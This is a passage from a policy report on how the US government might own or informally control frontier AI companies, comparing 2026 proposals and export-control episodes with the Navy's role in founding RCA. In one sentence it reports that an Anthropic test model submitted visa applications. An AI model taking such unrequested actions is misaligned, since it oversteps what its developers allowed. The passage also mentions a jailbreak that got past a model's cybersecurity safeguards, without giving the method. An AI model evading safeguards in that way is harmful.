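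Belfield argues against nationalising the companies. Buying them at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political resistance. He adds that the US government has had little interest or experience in running large enterprises for decades. Companies and investors are already willing to put tens of billions into frontier AI because they expect a return, and he concludes that letting them profit is the most likely way to get their active help.

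The argument for including allies is mostly about money and materials. Belfield puts the cost of chips, clusters and power plants in the hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions. The United States also depends on foreign companies for its chips, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands. Britain and Canada could contribute researchers, and Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries have plenty of energy. If excluded, these countries could in theory pool their resources in a project of their own. Belfield doubts they would, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence, but he thinks the possibility gives the allies some bargaining power.

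He considers several ways of making decisions, including unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution. All of them could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others. He compares this with the Joint Strike Fighter, a warplane programme in which allies have limited access and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first.

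Allies and companies would have no formal vote, but Belfield argues that they could raise objections and withdraw. The main incentive for companies to join Belfield's scheme is access to advanced chips, so a company that left could lose the means to train its next model. This would give the government leverage that the Navy lacked once it had helped RCA get started. It also makes the companies' participation less voluntary than the word "partnership" suggests.

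Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes progress in AI will continue to depend largely on more computing power. If cheaper methods let many groups build equally capable models, a single shared cluster and control over who could use it would matter much less.

#### CERN or Intelsat?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. The idea returned to the news in October 2026. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information based on unnamed sources, describes an internal briefing by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He reportedly listed three ways in which the development of superintelligence might end:

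- An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all the frontier developers and audits their models before release.
- Under what he called the "Demis plan", the main developers merge or channel their research through one international consortium, which supplies frontier models to participating countries.
- One company's AI learns to improve itself, and the company becomes strong enough to shut out every rival.

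Altman called the last of these "terrible" and reportedly preferred the agency. That fits his Financial Times article in the summer, which, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. Such a forum would restrain competing companies without merging them. Altman also reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, so his remarks are weak evidence that the company would volunteer for a merger.

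The reported version of the Demis plan leaves out who would own the consortium, how its members would vote and what would happen to the companies' existing products. The comparison with CERN does not help much with these questions, because CERN does basic research and has few customers to compete for, whereas a body that supplied frontier models to many countries would provide a commercially valuable service.

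Intelsat, Comsat's international partner, is a closer precedent in this respect. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed it as a model for an international AI project. Intelsat's members owned it jointly, and their votes depended largely on how much they had invested. The United States began with a majority, which shrank as other countries took larger shares. At least in its early years, an AI consortium like this could address Belfield's worry that the United States would be outvoted, while giving other members more than a right to be consulted.

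### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Plans for public ownership have moved faster, partly because the US government has recently become used to buying shares. In August 2025, days after President Trump called on the chief executive of the chip maker Intel to resign, the government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10 percent of the company. Intel described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value later reached as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion.

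By late 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The terms vary widely. At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. Congress did not approve these investments, and Mint reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested. In November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

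#### OpenAI's 5 percent

On 2 June 2026 Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss a public stake in them. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was already discussing a 5 percent stake with the government. Altman had raised the idea with Trump, the Commerce Secretary and the Treasury Secretary.

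OpenAI suggested that each leading American developer put 5 percent of its shares into an investment vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. There was no sign that the other companies had agreed. According to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026), no one had settled whether the shares would carry votes, who would hold them or whether existing investors' holdings would be diluted.

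The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation in July. At the $1.25 trillion valuation investors accepted in November, it would be worth $62.5 billion. These are paper values, so a fund would have to sell shares or receive dividends before it could pay citizens.

In these talks the company approached the government, whereas in 1919 officers went to General Electric with a request. OpenAI had just delayed the wider release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want friendly relations. According to The Tech Portal, a company in its position would want a stable relationship with the government on matters including model releases, export controls and energy access. None of the reported terms promised OpenAI anything on these matters. If the company hoped for favours anyway, the bargain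 would be as informal as the Navy's early understanding with RCA, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the government was keeping its side.

In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says he thinks a government stake might reassure investors who are nervous about regulation. But he warns that other countries could then demand their own stakes before letting American AI companies into their markets.

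The fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to NDTV's *OpenAI May Offer 5% Stake To US Government Under New Proposal*. The Intel deal went ahead without one, so the administration might find a way to accept the shares. A permanent fund that paid dividends to citizens would be harder to create by executive action. OpenAI and the government do not appear to have announced an agreement by December 2026, and OpenAI has postponed its public listing, which removes one reason to reach one quickly.

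#### Sharing the money without the votes

In April, OpenAI had published a related idea for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and could distribute the returns directly to citizens. Anthropic suggested a "digital dividend" that the government would fund by taxing AI companies. A tax would give the public some of the money without making the government a shareholder.

Two companies have since announced schemes they would run themselves. In October Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline it had not yet disclosed. The fund might give to nonprofits, support workers affected by AI or pay particular groups of people directly.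 Anthropic would own the fund, so the government would get neither shares nor votes.

SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to give one share to every active Trump Account, an investment account that the government has opened for American children. Musk has promised each account a second share from his own holding. Together, the two shares would be worth about $255 at the price in BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million*. Because the shares would be spread across tens of millions of children, nobody would hold enough to influence the company on the public's behalf.

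#### Sanders's 50 percent levy

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control of AI companies as well as money from them. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. An independent commission would hold the shares and vote them. The President would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

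In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal public representation on company boards. Board seats could matter more than shareholder votes, because directors can consider whether to train or release a particular model, while shareholders seldom vote on such decisions.

The levy would reach well beyond frontier developers. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it would apply to any company with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including income from data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company that also had other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The two parts could not own each other's stock, lend to each other or share directors. Google and Microsoft have built AI into many of their products, so 90 days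 looks unrealistic for them.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion in shares and could initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year from a 5 percent dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion, enough for these payments, but companies that spend heavily on data centres may not have that much cash to distribute. The fund might then have to sell shares to make the payments, which would gradually reduce its votes. The office also argues that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not lose money it had invested, because it would not have paid for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

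Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with Alaska and Norway because their funds invest income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies in effect that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public already has a claim on them. People who accept this still have to explain why the public's share should be half, when OpenAI offers 5 percent on similar grounds.

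CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass, and Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. His attention may also have shifted. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reports that he made that declaration in a speech on 2 December. Citing Axios, the Romanian site HotNews.ro writes in *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* that he plans to reintroduce a different bill in 2027, which would suspend the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

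### Control without a takeover

"Soft Nationalization," the 2024 paper that introduced the term, is a forecast and explicitly does not recommend any of the measures it describes. It predicts that the US government will respond to each new security concern with whatever measure seems sufficient and feasible at the time. Over several years, these measures could give the government a great deal of control over AI companies while leaving them privately owned.

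They listed thirteen groups of measures. At the mild end, the government might monitor a company's operations or require better cybersecurity. It might go on to restrict customers, vet employees, classify research or allocate computing power. The list also includes buying shares, so the Intel deal and the talks with OpenAI could be steps in this process as well as separate proposals.

Three imagined scenarios show how the level of government control might depend on events. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers in 2027, and the government responds with fairly light measures. In another, the government discovers in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and draws the AI companies further into defence work. The most drastic response comes in 2035, when a biotechnology startup develops an AI method that makes extremely dangerous viruses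 easy to design. The government takes over the startup and bans similar private research, but does not take over the large AI developers.

The forecast relies on the obstacles to a full takeover, including the size of the companies, the likely lawsuits and the American preference for private competition. A critic could reply that these obstacles would matter much less to a government that believed superintelligence was close and dangerous, since governments have overcome larger ones in wartime. The researchers answer that owning AI companies differs from controlling them. If the government mainly cares about weapons, cyberattacks and keeping technology from China, it can control those uses without also managing a chatbot business.

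Events in 2026 gave this answer some support. The administration got OpenAI to delay a release and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, though it owned no part of either company. But a few months of such orders cannot show what a government would do in a much worse emergency. The forecast would also be hard to disprove, because almost any new measure short of a takeover would count in its favour.

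### The proposals beside RCA

These proposals mostly cite the Manhattan Project, CERN, Intelsat and Alaska's oil fund as precedents. The comparison with RCA in the table is this report's own, and some entries are inferred from incomplete plans.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who runs it | Firms left at the frontier | What the state gives | What right the state gains | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
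| RCA, 1919 | General Electric and other private shareholders | A private board | One in long-distance radio, at first | Persuasion, encouragement and help abroad | A guest at board meetings, if the directors agree | None |
| Single US project | The government controls the project; companies may stay private | Government leaders, under an expert board | None outside the project | Contracts, computing power and security | Direct command | An act for the board; the Defense Production Act may not be enough |
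| Allied partnership | Companies and governments; shares not settled | The US government, after consulting the others | Eventually one joint project | Money, chips and security | The final decision | Agreements with allies, and funding from Congress |
| CERN or Intelsat for AI | An international consortium | Its members; votes could follow investment | One joint developer | Probably money | Access to models, and perhaps a vote | Probably an international agreement |
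| 5 percent stakes | Private shareholders, with 5 percent in a public fund | The companies | All of them | Nothing in the reported terms | A share of returns; votes undecided | Probably an act of Congress |
| Sanders's levy | Private shareholders and the public, half each | The companies, with public directors | All of them, separated from other businesses | Nothing | Half the votes and equal board representation | The proposed act |
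| Intel stake, 2025 | Private shareholders, with about 10 percent held by the government | Intel | All of them | Up to $8.9 billion | A passive shareholding | No new act, but the authority for such deals is largely untested |
| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders | The companies, under growing restrictions | Several | Contracts and other support, in some cases | Different powers over different activities | A mixture of existing powers and new laws |

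None of the AI proposals combines a near-monopoly with almost no formal power for the state, as RCA did. Proposals that would result in a single frontier project put the US government in command of it, or at least give governments a say through a consortium. Several companies would compete under the proposals that leave private managers in charge. An AI company could still end up in RCA's position without anyone proposing it, if officials favoured one developer for security reasons and its rivals fell behind.

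Arrangements that need less legislation are also likely to come first. General Electric could found RCA quickly because it did not wait for a charter. Share purchases and informal pressure would avoid a similar wait today. Sanders's levy and a project with a properly independent board would both need approval from Congress, which was slow to regulate RCA.

RCA's articles limited foreign ownership, but the reported terms of the 5 percent plan include no such limit. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's fundraising in the autumn of 2026, and in February the Saudi company Humain became what Nairametrics calls a significant minority shareholder in xAI.

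## How much informal control does Washington already have over AI companies?

In June 2026 US officials ordered restrictions on two leading AI models, and within hours nobody could use them. Officials have much less power to find out what is happening inside the companies, and depend mostly on what the companies agree to tell them. President Trump has rejected pleas for more regulation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. His administration has worked instead through requests, government contracts and existing export laws.

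### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026), gave officials up to 30 days to examine a model, but no company had to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step (Fortune, 2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he thought the companies had all agreed to the reviews. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) quotes him giving credit to "even Anthropic".

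Eight days later, on Friday 12 June, the government moved from requests to orders. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public that week. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter. He cited laws that let the government restrict exports of civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence.

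The letter also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It kept its other models available but switched both affected models off for everyone, Americans included, instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. The order therefore had a much wider effect than its wording required. A company that could check its users' nationality quickly might have kept serving Americans.

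The two sides disagree about what led to the order. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for it. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let people use Fable 5 for cybersecurity tasks the company had blocked. It described the problem as narrow and the order as a misunderstanding. Michael said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull the jailbroken model back, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

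Both accounts come from interested parties. Michael had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months, and the company had just filed confidentially to go public, so it had good reason to play down the problem. They agree that a jailbreak prompted the order but disagree about whether the government had first asked Anthropic to act. If Michael is right, the government used the export order to penalize Anthropic for refusing a request.

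The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral (*US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). The Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models by 1 July, still without explaining them (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It is unclear what assurances, if any, Anthropic gave in return.

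The partial release shows how far Washington's control had spread in two weeks. Lutnick's letter dealt with foreigners, yet Anthropic was waiting for permission to serve organisations in its own country. The letter may still explain this, since most large American organisations employ some foreign nationals. But in practice officials were deciding which American organisations could have the model.

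### OpenAI's delayed launch

On the day Anthropic got part of its access back, OpenAI announced it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners would get the model at first, and OpenAI shared their details with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

The concerns came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before hostile governments got the model, according to Kundu (2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). It was unclear how officials would choose who qualified for access. Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would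 be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public, he said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The request went further than the executive order. According to news reports, the order offered the government a month to examine a model but no say over who could buy it. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but warned that it should not become a permanent standard.

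Of the 2026 episodes, this one most resembles the Navy's request to General Electric in April 1919. In both cases, officials cited national security to ask a company to put off a profitable sale, and the company agreed without a legal order. Unlike General Electric's directors, OpenAI had a recent example of what might happen if it refused, because a competitor had just lost its two best models for two weeks. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and it said publicly that cooperating was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Nobody outside the talks can say whether fear or commercial sense influenced OpenAI more.

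### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon had tried to change Anthropic's behaviour earlier in the year, mainly by threatening to stop buying from it. Michael took charge of the military's AI work in August 2025 and began reading contracts signed under President Biden. Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model on the Defense Department's classified systems. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that Michael found dozens of restrictions in the contracts. He worried that if an operator broke the terms of service, the software could "just stop in the middle of an operation".

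Michael wanted suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic said it sought only two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In an interview reported in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*, Michael compared the models to aircraft. He said that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane, and that an AI company should not set such limits either. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the Pentagon made military decisions.

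Michael's worry about software that might stop working in combat was reasonable, and the government was free to choose another supplier, but it went much further. Around the beginning of March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" under a rule meant to keep foreign adversaries out of national security systems. The designation also affected Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the military had built the model deeply into its classified systems. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) says these included systems in use in the Iran war.

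Hours after Hegseth's declaration, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. A statement by Altman suggested that the department had accepted similar restrictions from OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's later description of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as companies willing to work under the department's standard terms. If Altman's account was accurate, the government punished one company for asking for roughly what it gave another, and the dispute had more to do with personalities or politics than with autonomous weapons. If the department got unrestricted use from OpenAI, it at least applied the same rule to both companies.

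Anthropic sued over the designation. The case was still open in mid-2026, when lawyers writing in Mondaq expected a resolution in late summer or autumn. The Pentagon had not softened its position by October, when Michael said that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. Anthropic had not dropped its two limits to get its contracts back, either. Losing government business hurts, but the company had other customers and a valuation above $900 billion. American Marconi had been easier to influence before the First World War. It changed its sales methods after Hooper told it why the Navy was not buying.

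The government may gain more from the example this dispute sets for other suppliers than from the dispute itself. It has proposed contract terms that would let it freely use every AI tool it buys, and those suppliers now know what can happen if they refuse.

#### A threat to use export controls again

On 19 October The Information published an interview in which Michael supported using export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. A White House official had already mentioned such controls as a possible "stick". Michael compared them to past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and named Justice Department enforcement as another option. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes his position as a vow to use a range of executive tools to check the companies'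 behaviour.

Michael's threat leaves unclear what counts as cooperation. An export control has an obvious purpose if a foreign military could use a model to break into American computers, but its purpose is much harder to see if a company has only been slow to report an accident or has refused the Pentagon's contract terms. A company that received an order for either of the last two reasons could argue in court that the government was using the law to punish it, but it would have to be willing to keep its product off the market while the judges decided.

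### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Alongside these threats, the administration has built a voluntary system of oversight. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed what he called an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made four commitments, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists them:

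- strong internal controls to monitor what their AI systems can do
- internal teams to carry out that monitoring
- cooperation with independent outside auditors
- an independent committee to oversee the teams

The committee is to be drawn from each company's board. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the agreement creates no legally binding rules. Trump has called it "morally binding". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

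On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). This gives the companies a clearer point of contact than Young had in 1921, when he complained that several departments were running radio policy at once.

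The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. The charter gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the National Cyber Director are to run a working group on the Accord; Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks; and the President's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

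By then, one of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders had used the case to warn AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not cite a law that required notification.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Under a memorandum of 13 October, the task force is to coordinate the department's AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review (2026). Much of its work concerns criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, so it is only partly a check on the developers. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or settle a case. The same article warns that this could slow investigations and would give companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

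The six companies that signed the Accord met administration officials on 3 December and accepted a timetable, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place |
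| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. They do less to make the audits demanding. The standards are internal, and the companies say only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. At that point the Force still had more than two months to finish its main task. So far the administration has a charter, two task forces, a report in preparation and a set of dates. It is too early to call any of this a failure, and there is no audit yet to judge it by.

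### How do these levers compare with the Navy's?

The government has used three levers on AI companies in 2026, and has mostly left a fourth, new legislation, alone.

| Lever | Main use in 2026 | Why a company complies | What the Navy had in 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The GPT-5.6 delay, 30-day reviews and the Accord | Goodwill, public pressure and fear of the other levers | The same request to General Electric, with no legal power behind it |
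| Purchase | The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic | To keep government business | Orders it could withhold, until RCA's partners became its main suppliers |
| Export control | The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Criminal and civil penalties | Nothing similar |
| Statute | No new law in the administration's plans | A legal duty, if Congress creates one | A bill for government radio that Congress had shelved |

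The government's power to control exports is the biggest change since 1919. Bullard could only appeal to the patriotism of General Electric's directors. An order like Lutnick's would have quickly blocked the sale to British Marconi, although a lawyer might have objected that Britain was not an adversary.

Officials can also use this power repeatedly, because AI developers release new models every few months and the government could demand a licence for each. The Navy, by contrast, had used up most of its influence over RCA by March 1920. The government also has more suppliers to choose from. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The Navy largely lost that kind of choice once Westinghouse joined RCA.

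Export controls only restrict who gets access. They do not regulate how a company trains a model, what it tests or which accidents it reports. A developer that employed only Americans and sold only to Americans could avoid most of these controls, although it would give up a huge market and many of its researchers.

They are also too severe for most offences. The June 2026 order took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. If the government responded to a late incident report in the same way, it would anger the public and damage an industry it wants to lead the world. Companies know this, so the threat is most believable in an emergency and much less believable during the routine supervision that might prevent one.

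The state again relies on goodwill for that supervision. Developers choose whether to submit a model for the 30-day review, and under the Accord they hire their own auditors and set their own internal standards. The government's position is close to Bullard's when he was a guest at RCA's board meetings. AI companies in 2026 have more reason to be forthcoming than RCA had, because the government's invitation to cooperate is backed by a threat. Even so, officials cannot ask about a problem nobody has mentioned to them.

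The government also depends on the companies for military work, a kind of dependence the Navy would have recognised. The Pentagon needed six months to remove a product that Trump wanted gone immediately. The more of its work the military hands to two or three suppliers, the harder it will be to threaten to drop any of them.

### Is flexible control better than fixed rules?

Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The government restricted Fable 5 only a few days after it became public. Congress took more than seven years after RCA's founding to create a radio regulator. A law detailing the AI models of 2026 might be out of date before it took effect. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries. He cited the risk models that financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission,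 according to Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*, a repost of an ABC News report. Clayton also said the Force would examine current law and discuss what Congress might do.

His example somewhat weakens his argument. Banks do discuss their risk models with regulators, but the law also lets those regulators inspect a bank's books and penalise it without shutting it down. The Force holds similar discussions but has no inspectors.

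Anthropic made the main case that the government's conduct is arbitrary. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In the statement, carried in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company said that the June order failed this test. It also argued that withdrawing every model with a comparable weakness would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is a serious one, because few if any models have proved immune to jailbreaks. A rule that blocks models over jailbreaks therefore needs to specify how bad a jailbreak must be.

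Customers have a similar complaint. Mondaq's lawyers warn that businesses abroad could lose American AI tools they depend on, under a framework that is nominally voluntary but backed by immediate export controls. Altman also objects to officials choosing customers. A customer that does not know the criteria cannot tell whether it lost access because it was a security risk or because it had offended someone.

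Other critics think the oversight is empty, mostly referring to the Accord and the Force. ABC News found Trump's announcement of the Force "thin on details", with no specific oversight of AI development. This criticism and the charge of arbitrariness are both fair, but they apply to different parts of the system. An official who can remove a model without giving a reason still cannot require a company to hand over an audit.

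The need for speed justifies an emergency order, but it does not explain why the Commerce Department gave no reasons once the emergency had passed. A statute could let officials restrict a model immediately, require them to give written reasons within a week, and allow the company to appeal. Confidential evidence would not be a major obstacle, because a judge could review it in private. Officials would lose some freedom to bargain, which may be one reason the administration has not asked for such a law.

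The next Congress may be more interested, since Democrats won both chambers in November. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gives early counts of at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats. Novak expects the new majorities to investigate companies that worked closely with Trump, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) makes the same prediction, but these are journalists' forecasts. The Democrats do not appear to have settled on an AI programme by early December. Senator Sanders is planning his own bill to suspend advanced AI development.

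Trump could veto a new law, but Congress could open an inquiry without his approval. The inquiry into RCA made the company's contracts public in 1923, years before any court acted. In 2027, congressional committees could use subpoenas to find out what Anthropic promised before the Commerce Department lifted its order, and how officials chose the first customers for GPT-5.6.

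## Would a champion or a consortium make frontier AI more secure?

A single frontier AI project would probably be easier to guard against thieves than several companies, though the government could provide much of the same protection without a merger. It is less clear that one project would be more cautious, or better at stopping AI systems from causing harm on their own. Most of the arguments apply whether the government or a private champion runs the project.

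### Why weights are harder to hold than an alternator

In 1919 General Electric could keep its alternator from Marconi by declining to sell it, because the machine was hard to copy. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are easier to take because they are a computer file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million. Running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids most of the expense and can use the model without its owner's restrictions.

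Training methods are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on consultations with twenty experts, who worried most about people leaking them. An employee can give away an important idea in a conference talk or a chat at a party. A stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, but a company that has those can apply it to every later model. A champion could refuse to sell its weights, but it could not stop rivals from discovering its methods independently, which may take anywhere from weeks to years.

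Advanced chips are a closer match for the alternator. Belfield points out that many of the steps in making them can be done by only one to three companies in the world. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has six to 59 manufacturers. Washington can restrict chip sales without merging the companies that train models, so it does not need a new RCA to use the method that worked on the alternator for a few years.

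### Can a company keep out a foreign intelligence agency?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of protection.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
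| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guesses that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker notes that companies do not state their levels publicly, so these are outsiders' estimates.

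RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that level 5 has to withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

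A company can pay for guards, encryption and shielded buildings, but it cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting, but leave open whether these would be enough without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. To protect methods at the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also restrict employees' travel and publications. A company may struggle to impose these restrictions on researchers who can work elsewhere.

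The case for one project is that the government has a limited number of people who know how to defend against foreign agencies, and they could protect one organisation better than several. RAND advises companies to keep model weights on fewer systems and give fewer people access to them, and some of its experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access. A merger would make it easier to reduce the number of systems and the number of people with access.

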